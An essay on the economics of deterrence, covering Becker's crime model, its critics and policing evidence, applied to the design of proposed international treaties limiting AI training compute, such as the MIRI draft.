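# Certainty versus severity of punishment, from the economics of crime to AI compute treaties

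## Two ways to make a violation not worth committing

Deterrence is the prevention of an act by the threat of a penalty. Legislators rely on it when they set fines and prison terms, and governments rely on it when they sign arms-control treaties and tell each other how they will respond to a breach. The strength of the threat depends on how likely a violator is to be punished and how severe the punishment is, and either can change without the other. An authority that wants fewer violations can hire more inspectors to make punishment more likely, or it can raise the penalty. Economists and criminologists have argued since the 1960s about which works better. Anyone drafting a treaty to limit the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now faces the same choice, with no record of past violations to learn from.

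If one authority fines one in ten violators 1,000 and another fines one in two violators 200, a violation costs 100 on average under both. The two threats therefore deter equally anyone who considers only that average. Such a person would comply under either authority if they stood to gain 90 by breaking the rule, and would break it under either if they stood to gain 150.

The two authorities differ in other respects. A person who breaks the rule ten times has about a 35 per cent chance of never being fined by the first authority, and about a one in a thousand chance of never being fined by the second. A person who owns only 400 cannot pay 1,000, so the first threat costs that person 40 on average while the second still costs 100. But a cautious person with savings to lose may dread the rare large fine more than the common small one. Whether the two deter equally therefore depends on how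 much money potential violators have and how they view risk. The first authority is also much cheaper to run, since the second has to catch five times as many people.

### Certainty, severity and swiftness

The chance that a violation leads to a penalty is its *certainty*, and the size of the penalty when it comes is its *severity*. Multiply them and the result is the *expected penalty*, the 100 of the example:

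expected penalty = certainty × severity

A third quantity, *swiftness*, is how soon the penalty follows the violation (criminologists call it celerity). Most theories leave it out. Nagin gives two reasons in *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence. Swiftness is hard to measure, and its effect is unclear even in theory. Anyone who owes a fine gains by paying later, but a person facing prison may rationally want to get it over with.

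The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. For a crime, as Nagin points out, these are the probability of arrest, the probability of conviction after arrest, and so on. For a treaty, two matter most. The *detection probability* is the chance that somebody discovers the violation, and the *response probability* is the chance that the other parties then impose a penalty. A certainty of one in ten could mean that inspectors discover half of all violations and governments act on a fifth of those. It could also mean that inspectors discover one violation in ten and governments always act. The expected penalty is the same in both cases, but more inspectors would help a great deal in the second, while in the first they would mostly produce discoveries that nobody acts on. Nagin sees no reason in principle why equal increases in different probabilities should deter equally,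 and his reading of the evidence is that the risk of getting caught matters most.

The distinction goes back to the Enlightenment. Cesare Beccaria, the Milanese author of *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), held that what restrains crime is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility", and that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression if it is certain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Nagin counts with Beccaria as a founder of deterrence theory, argued that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be to outweigh the gain from the offence. Bentham's claim rests on this calculation rather than on what impresses people, and the economist Gary Becker built on it in his 1968 model. Becker's model led to the argument that rare but very severe penalties are the cheapest way to deter, though most criminologists have ended up closer to Beccaria's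 view.

### What a compute treaty would limit

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A *compute treaty* is an international agreement that limits or monitors the chips and data centres used to build advanced AI. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Its Technical Governance Team published the text in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that restraint by one country would achieve little. By their estimate, an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is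 a reason to have a treaty, but also a reason a party to one might be tempted to cheat.

Inspectors would watch chips rather than the software people fear, mostly because chips are easier to find. Software can be copied for free and fits on a disk, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, considers other things an inspector might count, such as electricity or algorithms, and notes that these have broader uses than AI chips do. The supply chain for chips is also very narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause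 on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by researchers who favour a pause.

All this holds only for large projects. The researchers writing in Mint concede that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

The MIRI draft puts numbers on these ideas. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs, and hardware in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any group of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft also sets three thresholds for training. The last column of the table gives the calculated time the largest unmonitored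 cluster would take to reach each threshold if its chips ran at their full rated speed.

| Amount of training | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed only with advance reporting, approval and monitoring | about 7 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Prohibited | about 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP of any training | Prohibited | about 2 years |

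The prohibitions would immediately rule out training at scales developers already use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about four times the upper limit, and by MIRI's count about 30 models had already passed ten times that limit in 2025. The team chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. The limits would also need revision as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year through such improvements, which is why the draft restricts some AI research as well as hardware.

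They intend the 16-chip limit to make an illegally large training run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. That seems right for a model trained from scratch, since reaching the training limit would take two years at full speed, or about four at the 50 per cent utilisation they assume when estimating costs. It is less convincing for post-training, because a violator who started with an existing model could pass the post-training limit in about five months at the same utilisation, on a cluster too small to need monitoring. The duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP would depend largely on honesty at this scale, because 16 chips can reach that threshold in a week or two.

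The first parties would be the United States and China. They alone would initially make up the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Other countries would join later. Taiwan poses a difficulty, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

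In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of compute treaty, which they call a hardwired pause. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes the proposal in an interview with two of them. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Inspectors would then have less to check in data centres and more to check at chip factories.

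### None is in force

As of late November 2026, compute treaties exist only as proposals. The closest thing to one is a set of understandings between Washington and Beijing, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classed these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they include no means of verification or enforcement. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

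Presidents Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The agreement would not limit chips or training anyway. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government does restrict chips, but alone and against China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced processors, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

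United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons, a related subject, ended on 21 November with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty is missing. MIRI answers that political will for a policy is often missing until it appears quite suddenly.

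### Better detection or heavier penalties?

Suppose the political will did appear, but negotiators had limited money and limited tolerance for intrusion. They would have to decide whether to seek better detection or heavier penalties. Better detection requires inspectors, records of every chip sold, sensors in data centres and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and all of these measures would give a rival some view of things a government would prefer to hide. Heavier penalties, which in the MIRI draft can go as far as military force, require almost nothing at signing. They are harder to carry out, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and a threat does not work as a severe penalty if everyone expects it to lapse.

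Criminology suggests spending on detection. That may well be the right answer for treaties, but the research is about individuals, mostly ones tempted by ordinary crime, and some of the reasons behind the advice may not carry over. One explanation Nagin gives for the strength of certainty is that arrest has consequences beyond the sentence. Family and friends disapprove, and the offender may lose a job or a place in the community. These consequences can be worse than the formal sentence, and they follow the arrest whatever the sentence turns out to be. A government caught with a hidden data centre would suffer some embarrassment, but studies of individual offenders can't show whether that would matter as much to a government as losing a job matters to a burglar.

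Detection also has different consequences under a treaty than in policing. Police who make an arrest hand the case to prosecutors and courts whose job is to deal with it. In nuclear non-proliferation, as Baker and colleagues describe it, the IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council, and the states decide what to do. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council may order remedies once it confirms a violation, but it acts by consensus, which requires both the United States and China to agree, so either could block remedies for its own violation. Parties could still act on their own. Better detection does little for deterrence if the probability of a response stays close to zero.

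The violator is also different, because a government can assign an intelligence service to hiding what it does. Baker and colleagues assume that verification has to work against states determined to conceal their activities. But some differences may favour severity. A foreign ministry has lawyers who will read the penalty clause before the state breaks the treaty, whereas most thieves don't study the penalty before they steal.

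The largest difference may be in what counts as success. A city that cuts burglary by a fifth has done well, even though other burglaries still happen. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that prevents the forbidden act entirely, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. A government that shared this belief would hardly need deterring. The greater concern is a government that expects to control what it builds and sees a very large *prize*, meaning what a violator gains if the violation succeeds. At the extreme, the prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A fine of 1,000 means little to a violator who will be strong enough to refuse to pay it by the time it is due.

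## Becker's model and its case for severity

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker treated breaking a rule as a choice under risk, like placing a bet. He assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Most intellectual discussion of crime in the 1950s and 1960s had attributed it to mental illness or social oppression. Becker meant his model to cover every kind of violation, from murder to tax evasion and illegal parking.

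Becker's idea began with a parking decision in the 1960s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalls driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral examination. He could pay for a car park or leave the car illegally on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, and chose the street. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners.

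### The violator's calculation

Becker writes the value of committing an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

*Y* is the violator's income from the offence, including the money value of any thrill or satisfaction. *f* is the severity of the punishment, also in money, which is the amount of a fine or, for a prison sentence, the lost earnings plus the value the person places on the lost freedom. *p* is the certainty of punishment. *U* is a utility function, which converts an amount of money into how much the person values having it. *EU* is expected utility, the average utility of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The person commits the offence if *EU* is higher than the utility of the best alternative use of their time and money.

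Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive:

∂EU/∂p = U(Y − f) − U(Y)

∂EU/∂f = −pU′(Y − f)

The left side of each line is the change in expected utility per unit change in p or f, with everything else held constant. U′ is the marginal utility of money, the value to the person of one more unit. Both expressions are negative for anyone who prefers more money to less, so in this model certainty and severity both deter.

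It is harder to see which deters more, because p is a probability and f is a sum of money. Economists get round this with *elasticities*. The elasticity of violations with respect to certainty is the percentage change in violations that a one per cent change in certainty produces, and the elasticity with respect to severity has the same form. In Becker's model p and f affect violations only through expected utility, so it is enough to ask whether a one per cent rise in p or a one per cent rise in f lowers expected utility more. The two losses are

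for p: one per cent of p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]

for f: one per cent of pfU′(Y − f)

Dividing both by pf leaves a simple comparison. Certainty has the larger elasticity if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] ÷ f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of a unit of money between Y − f and Y. The right side is the value of a unit at Y − f, which is what the violator has left after paying the penalty. If the utility curve bends the same way over the whole range, the average can exceed the value at the bottom only if money becomes more valuable to the person as they get more of it. Such a person prefers risk and would accept a fair bet for large stakes. For a risk-neutral person, every unit is worth the same, so the two sides are equal and so are the elasticities. For a risk-averse person, a unit is worth most when money is short, which is when a heavier penalty takes its extra units, so severity has the larger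 elasticity.

### The two fines again

The two fines from the earlier example, 1,000 with a probability of 10 per cent and 200 with a probability of 50 per cent, show the size of the effect. Suppose a violator will have 2,000 if nobody punishes them. If their utility is the square root of their wealth, they are risk averse, and their expected utility is

1,000 at 10 per cent: 0.1 × √1,000 + 0.9 × √2,000 ≈ 43.41

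200 at 50 per cent: 0.5 × √1,800 + 0.5 × √2,000 ≈ 43.57

The rare large fine leaves this person worse off, so it is the stronger deterrent. If their utility is instead the square of their wealth, they prefer risk, and the figures become

1,000 at 10 per cent: 0.1 × 1,000² + 0.9 × 2,000² = 3,700,000

200 at 50 per cent: 0.5 × 1,800² + 0.5 × 2,000² = 3,620,000

Now the frequent small fine deters more. Units of utility mean little on their own, so the table shows each threat as the certain loss the person would find equally bad.

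| Utility | Attitude to risk | 1,000 at 10% feels like losing | 200 at 50% feels like losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of wealth | Averse | 115 | 101 |
| Wealth itself | Neutral | 100 | 100 |
| Square of wealth | Preferring | 76 | 97 |

Becker used this result to interpret a common belief among judges and lawyers that the chance of conviction mattered more than the sentence. Early estimates from American crime data seemed to support this belief, but as far as he could tell, none of the prominent theories of crime explained it. In his model, the only possible explanation was that offenders on balance prefer risk. It followed that crime does not pay, in the sense that people who like risk will accept a lower average income in order to take it.

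A ratio of two elasticities is limited evidence for that conclusion about the character of burglars. Amherst College's teaching note *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* makes the same comparison with logarithmic utility and suggests that the empirical studies may instead have missed something relevant about criminal behaviour.

### What a violator loses by being caught

Becker's Y stands for the income from the offence, and the violator has it whether or not punishment follows. Brown and Reynolds (1973), in *Crime and "Punishment"*, started instead from the wealth a person has before doing anything. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, a survey of the field, gives their version as

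EU = pU(W − f) + (1 − p)U(W + g)

where *W* is initial wealth and *g* is the gain from the offence. The person offends if this is higher than U(W), the utility of staying put. The change looks like bookkeeping, but a punished violator now ends up with W − f, having lost the gain as well as paid the penalty. Certainty has the larger elasticity if

U(W + g) − U(W − f) > fU′(W − f)

For a risk-neutral person, this reduces to g + f > f, which is true whenever the gain g is positive. Such a person therefore responds more to certainty than to severity, even without a taste for risk. A one per cent rise in p raises the expected loss of both g and f by one per cent, while a one per cent rise in f raises only the expected penalty.

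A risk-averse person can respond the same way. The square-root violator, with initial wealth of 2,000 and facing a fine of 200 at 50 per cent, is undecided when the gain is about 210. Undecided people are those whose behaviour a small change in policy will alter. At that point, a one per cent rise in certainty lowers expected utility almost twice as much as a one per cent rise in the fine. Facing a fine of 1,000 at 10 per cent, the same person is undecided at a gain of about 132, and there the fine has slightly more effect than certainty. A person whose attitude to risk stays the same can therefore respond more to certainty or more to the fine, depending on the penalty. As Eide notes, Becker's inference about risk preference no longer follows.

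All this depends on the violator losing the gain when punished. Someone who is fined but keeps the proceeds ends up with W + g − f, which is Becker's equation with W + g in place of Y, so his inference holds again. Under a compute treaty, certainty has extra force if inspectors find an illegal training run while it is still going and the parties stop it, because the violator then loses the gain as well as facing any penalty. Certainty has no such advantage if inspectors find the run after the violator has copied the finished model somewhere safe.

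Later economists built more elaborate models, in which people divide their wealth or their working hours between legal and illegal activities. According to Eide's summary, a higher probability of arrest reduces crime in these models whatever people's attitude to risk, but the effect of a harsher penalty depends on the model and on that attitude. In models where people divide their time, a heavier penalty resembles a wage cut for illegal work. Some people respond to a wage cut by doing less of the work and others by doing more of it to make up their income, and for people who prefer risk the theory does not determine which response will be larger. In some versions, harsher penalties can increase crime regardless of people's attitude to risk. These are theoretical possibilities, and the models do not show how often they occur.

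### The Becker proposition

So far only the violator has been choosing. Becker's larger question was what the authority should choose, given that catching people costs money. He adds up the losses to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

*O* is the number of offences, which depends on p and f. *D* is the net damage from those offences, or the harm to others minus the offenders' gains. *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p. The last term is the cost of punishment. A share p of the O offences is punished, each punishment costs the offender f, and *b* converts the offender's cost into society's. For a fine, b is about zero, because the treasury receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers pay for guards and buildings.

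Suppose that offenders are risk neutral, and that the authority divides p by five and multiplies f by five. The expected penalty pf stays the same, so the number of offences, the damage and the total cost of punishment do too, but C falls. The authority can keep saving money by repeating this step for as long as it can raise the penalty. If offenders are risk averse, the case is stronger, because the rarer, larger penalty also deters more of them. The *Becker proposition* is that the cheapest way to deter is a very severe penalty imposed with low probability.

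Becker thought the argument might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England punished convicted criminals harshly while the chance of catching them stayed low. A government that cuts spending on police and courts and lengthens sentences sees a saving and no obvious cost. But he did not think the policy was generally right. He believed that offenders prefer risk, and under that assumption the best policy in his model was a moderate penalty with a real chance of conviction. The proposition named after him describes what follows if offenders do not prefer risk.

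Becker also qualified Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. He showed that the rule holds when the authority can't control how certain punishment is. When the authority can choose both certainty and severity, they often move together. For example, a more harmful offence justifies both more spending on detection and a heavier penalty. Bentham's rule therefore applies to negotiators who take today's monitoring technology as given, but it may not hold if they can pay for better monitoring.

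Many readers find it strange that the cost function counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asked what evidence there was that society puts a positive value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. If those gains are left out, every offence counts as more harmful. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, reply that this would mainly justify more deterrence, and so a higher penalty and a higher probability of detection. Leaving the gains out seems the more natural assumption for a treaty whose supporters want to prevent the forbidden act altogether.

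### Limited wealth

Becker's case for severity assumes that the penalty can keep rising, but a fine cannot exceed what the violator owns. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, build this limit into the model. If people are risk-neutral, the authority can save money by raising the fine and spending less on detection until the fine reaches the limit, so the best fine is the person's entire wealth.

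This limit sets a minimum probability of punishment, though it gives no reason to lower the fine. To deter someone who owns 2,000 and stands to gain 500, the authority must make punishment at least 25 per cent likely. If the gain is 1,500, it must be at least 75 per cent likely. If the gain is above 2,000, even a certain fine will not deter that person unless the authority also takes back the gain or adds another sanction. For serious crime, the added sanction is usually prison, partly because, according to Polinsky and Shavell, people who commit such crimes tend to have very few assets.

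They add that an authority should tolerate some violations that do more harm than good. If the expected fine equals the harm, the last few people it deters would have gained about as much from offending as others would have lost. Letting those few offend does almost no net harm and saves on enforcement. The reasoning is sound for parking or pollution, but it counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society and assumes that the harm is modest and known.

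Actual fines are far below the maximum, and Polinsky and Shavell consider this wasteful in many areas. When they wrote, most American parking fines were below $50. The tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment, so someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents. They argue that governments could double many fines and cut enforcement spending without losing any deterrence, though they also suspect that deterrence in these areas is already too low.

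### Risk aversion

To Becker, risk aversion seemed a further argument for rare, heavy penalties. Polinsky and Shavell reach the opposite conclusion because they count violators' dread of a large fine as a loss to society. For example, a fine of 1,000 with a probability of 8.8 per cent deters the square-root violator as strongly as a fine of 200 at 50 per cent, but it lowers the average payment from 100 to 88. Violators are no better off, because the extra risk offsets the smaller payment, but the treasury loses 12 per violation, which taxpayers must replace. If violators are risk-averse enough, the lost revenue outweighs the saving on inspectors.

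How much this matters depends on how many people break the rule. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish strict liability, where anyone who causes harm pays, from fault-based liability, where only those who fall below a required standard pay. If the standard is clear and the threat is strong enough, everyone meets it and nobody bears the risk of a fine, so the case for the maximum penalty returns. A ban on training above a threshold resembles the fault-based rule. Few negotiators would soften a treaty to spare a government that broke it the fear of punishment. The fear felt by compliant governments matters more, because a false alarm could expose them to the same penalty.

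### Costly punishment

Prison is expensive, and so are sanctions that interrupt trade, but expense alone does not justify making a punishment moderate. If the authority makes sentences five times longer and imprisons a fifth as many people, the prisons hold the same number as before. Polinsky and Shavell show that with risk-neutral offenders the longest possible sentence is still best, since it saves money on police and costs no more in prisons.

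The result changes if ten years in prison is less than ten times as bad as one. This is plausible because the first spell in prison brings most of the stigma, and people give less weight to years that are far off. Offenders then behave as if they preferred risk, whether or not they enjoy it, so the probability of punishment cannot fall in proportion as sentences get longer without weakening deterrence. For the violator with squared utility, a penalty of 1,000 must have a probability of 12.7 per cent to deter as well as a penalty of 200 at 50 per cent, which raises the average punishment from 100 to 127. This increase hardly matters when punishment is nearly free, but when punishment is expensive, it can cost the authority more than it saves on detection.

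Miceli (2019), in *The Social Cost of Crime*, doubts that even a terrible threat would deter everyone. Some people will offend anyway, because they see a very large gain or are not acting rationally, and society then has to pay for punishing them. The cost of a severe punishment therefore matters even if an authority hopes never to carry it out.

Severity may also reduce certainty. Becker, who credits the point to the economist Evsey Domar, notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Offenders may also work harder to avoid detection. Once p depends on f, the authority cannot choose the two independently. If doubling a penalty cuts the chance of conviction by more than half, the expected penalty falls. Similarly, if parties to a treaty are less likely to carry out a more drastic response, a threat of war might deter less than a threat of sanctions.

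### Punishing the innocent

Any system of enforcement will sometimes acquit a violator and sometimes punish someone who complied. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of police who stop drivers at random and test them for alcohol. Let p be the chance of being stopped, ε₁ the chance that the test clears a drunk driver, and ε₂ the chance that it condemns a sober one. A drunk driver expects to pay p(1 − ε₁)f and a sober driver expects to pay pε₂f. Driving drunk therefore adds only the difference to a driver's expected fine:

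(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)pf

Missed violations and false alarms weaken deterrence equally. If each occurs in 10 per cent of tests, an expected penalty of 100 deters only as much as one of 80 would without errors. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make obeying the rule less worthwhile, a point Stigler had already made about convicting innocent people.

Penalties need not be lower if people are risk-neutral, because a maximum fine imposed with low probability is still cheapest. The case for lower fines again comes from risk aversion, and it is stronger here than before. People who comply usually far outnumber those who do not, so they bear most of the dread that a very large fine creates. Polinsky and Shavell therefore accept that the best fine may be well below the maximum.

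Becker mentions a related objection, that rare, heavy penalties treat equally guilty people very unequally. He measures the inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the penalty by its average. That ratio is 1 when half of violators are punished, 3 when a tenth are, and about 10 when one in a hundred is. Anyone who cares about fairness between offenders might reasonably pay for more inspectors to reduce this inequality.

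### Keeping something in reserve for worse offences

Stigler's main objection concerns people the law has failed to deter. "If the thief has his hand cut off for taking five dollars," he writes, the thief may as well take $5,000. If the punishment for a minor assault is death, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. He calls the extra discouragement attached to a worse offence *marginal deterrence*. An authority that uses its maximum penalty for small offences loses this deterrence because it has no harsher penalty for serious ones.

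The remedy is to make penalties rise with the harm, so most penalties must be below the maximum. For penalties to rise steeply enough, the lowest may have to be too mild to deter lesser offences. Polinsky and Shavell show that it can be right to set the penalty for a lesser offence below the level that would be best if it were the only possible offence, so that people who are going to offend have a reason to choose it over a more harmful one.

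The MIRI draft clearly raises this problem because it has several thresholds. A government that expected the harshest response as soon as it passed the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would have nothing more to fear from passing the general limit of 10^24. It might also have nothing to gain by stopping once it was caught. A graduated scale would leave it a reason to stop, but would also make the response to the first breach milder.

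Miceli, like Polinsky and Shavell, points out that an authority can also create marginal deterrence through certainty. Police can put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than into catching those who release them, so the worse crime carries the higher expected penalty even if the sentences are the same. This is possible only if investigators can search for different offences separately. An officer in a patrol car at the roadside is as likely to catch drivers who speed as drivers who litter. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that where one inspection covers many offences, the authority has to inspect often enough to deter the worst of them. At that level of certainty, it can deter the rest with penalties well below the maximum.

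## Evidence that the risk of being caught deters

Becker's model predicts that more police will reduce crime, but most early tests did not find this effect. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 of which reported either that places with more police had more crime or that the two were unrelated.

In England and Wales in 2005–06, areas with 10 per cent more officers per head had about 8 per cent more crime per head, according to figures in *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008). The likely explanation is that cause runs in both directions. Police may reduce crime, but a city with rising crime also hires more police, so a simple comparison of cities mixes the two effects.

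To separate the two effects, researchers need a change in policing that has nothing to do with crime. The economist Steven Levitt used American elections, because cities tend to hire police around election time. In 1997 he reported that the extra officers reduced violent crime. Another economist, Justin McCrary, later found a mistake in the computation. When he corrected it, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

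Later researchers turned to terrorist attacks. A government that fears a second attack sends officers to the likely targets, whatever the local rate of car theft. Economists call this a *natural experiment*, an outside event that changes conditions in some places and leaves similar places for comparison. The usual calculation is

effect of police = change in crime where police arrived − change in crime elsewhere

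The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as the time of year. It gives the right answer only if crime in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new police, and if the new police don't affect crime in the comparison areas.

### Guards in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained records of car thefts in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. The neighbourhoods had 876 blocks, each about 100 metres of street, and 37 of the blocks contained a guarded building.

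Before the attack, thieves stole cars at similar rates on both kinds of block. Afterwards, the guarded blocks had 0.081 fewer thefts a month than the comparison implied, a fall of 75 per cent relative to the average of 0.108 on blocks further away. The guards had no measurable effect even one block away, except in August. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suspect this exception arose because thieves needed a few weeks to realise that the guards had to stay at their posts.

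Police can also reduce crime by putting thieves in prison, which criminologists call *incapacitation*. But that would reduce thefts on every block, so a drop only on the guarded blocks suggests deterrence.

To express the result as an elasticity, the two economists estimated how many police the blocks had before the guards were posted. The neighbourhood of Once had about 47 officers on duty at any time for 153 blocks, or 0.31 per block. A permanent guard raised that to one per block, an increase of about 223 per cent. Dividing the 75 per cent fall in thefts by this increase gives an elasticity of about −0.33. If only 60 per cent of the officers on duty were out on patrol, the increase was larger and the elasticity is −0.17.

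The guards were an expensive way to protect cars. Guarding one block cost about $3,428 a month in wages and prevented thefts worth about $680. The government had other reasons to pay for the guards, but the figures show why Becker worried about the cost of making punishment more certain.

The study's main weakness is that it rests on few thefts. A reduction of 0.081 thefts per block per month, on 37 blocks over five months, comes to about 15 cars. The government also banned parking directly outside some of the buildings, which left fewer cars to steal, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky measured the forbidden space and found that it could account for only about 0.012 of the 0.081.

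Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, raised more serious objections. Thieves may have moved to the next street, which would raise theft on the comparison blocks and make the guards seem more effective than they were. Also, more than half of the unguarded blocks were in Belgrano, the neighbourhood where thefts were most common, while most of the guarded blocks were in the other two neighbourhoods.

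They therefore separated unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guard from those further away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of thefts before the attack. In this comparison, the guards had no detectable effect on the blocks they protected, and thefts on the unguarded blocks nearby rose by 0.061 a month.

Thieves moving from guarded blocks to nearby ones cannot explain all of that rise, which was about 13 thefts a month across 218 nearby blocks. All the guarded blocks together had lost only about four cars a month before the attack. Donohue and colleagues allow for other causes, such as police leaving the surrounding streets to do guard duty. Their comparison is also weak in places. Ten of its 21 guarded blocks were in Once, where they had only six distant blocks to compare them with. Many of the guarded blocks they kept had no thefts before the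 attack, so guards could not have reduced thefts there. They conclude that the data do not support firm inferences either way, which seems right. The 75 per cent figure still appears often in discussions of policing, usually with more confidence than it deserves.

### London after the July 2005 bombings

The London evidence is stronger. After four bombs exploded on 7 July 2005, the Metropolitan Police concentrated officers in five central boroughs for six weeks. Officers worked overtime, so the rest of London kept its usual level of policing. Draca and colleagues also had records of the hours police worked in each borough, which nobody had for Buenos Aires.

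Draca, Machin and Witt compared each borough with itself in the same weeks of the previous year. Police hours in the five boroughs rose by about 34 per cent relative to the rest of London, and crime fell by about 11 per cent, so the elasticity of crime with respect to police hours was −0.32. *Panic on the streets of London* (2011), the published version of the study, puts it between −0.3 and −0.4.

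The pattern of crimes fits deterrence by visible police. Theft, robbery and violence fell, while burglary and criminal damage, which happen more often at night or in residential areas, did not. Crime also returned to normal when the extra officers left.

The bombings might also have reduced crime by keeping potential victims at home. Underground journeys in the five boroughs fell by 22 per cent relative to the rest of London. But passengers came back gradually over the rest of the year, whereas crime rose again as soon as the operation ended. Travel fell most at weekends, but leaving weekends out of the analysis barely changed the result.

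The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Draca and colleagues allowed each borough its own long-term trend in crime, the estimated fall shrank to about 6 per cent and the elasticity to −0.18. They found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring boroughs, but they could not tell whether it had moved within a borough or out of London.

### Other cities, and what the elasticities measure

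Other episodes also suggest that the risk of being caught deters crime. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Nagin reports that street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which is less affected by visible policing, rose less. In Cincinnati, police made fewer arrests for minor offences after a riot in 2001, and crime increased.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of establishing cause more directly, because chance decides which places get more police. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots", chosen at random, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin also cites a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. There was no evidence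 that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

| Place | Increase in police presence | Change in crime | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, guarded blocks | About 220% or more | Car thefts down 75% | −0.17 to −0.33 |
| London, five central boroughs | About 34% | All major crimes down 11% | −0.32 |
| Minneapolis, hot spots | About 100% | Calls about crime down 6–13% | −0.06 to −0.13 (calculated) |

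These elasticities measure how crime responds to the number of police, whereas Becker's model is about the probability of punishment. None of the three studies measured how much the extra officers changed that probability. Suppose doubling the patrols on a street raises the chance of being caught by only 20 per cent and cuts crime by 10 per cent. The elasticity with respect to police is then −0.1, but with respect to the chance of being caught it is −0.5. A policing elasticity is therefore not directly comparable with one for longer sentences. The policing studies are good evidence that a greater risk of being caught deters crime, but they cannot show on their own that it deters more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty.

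### Standing guard and catching offenders afterwards

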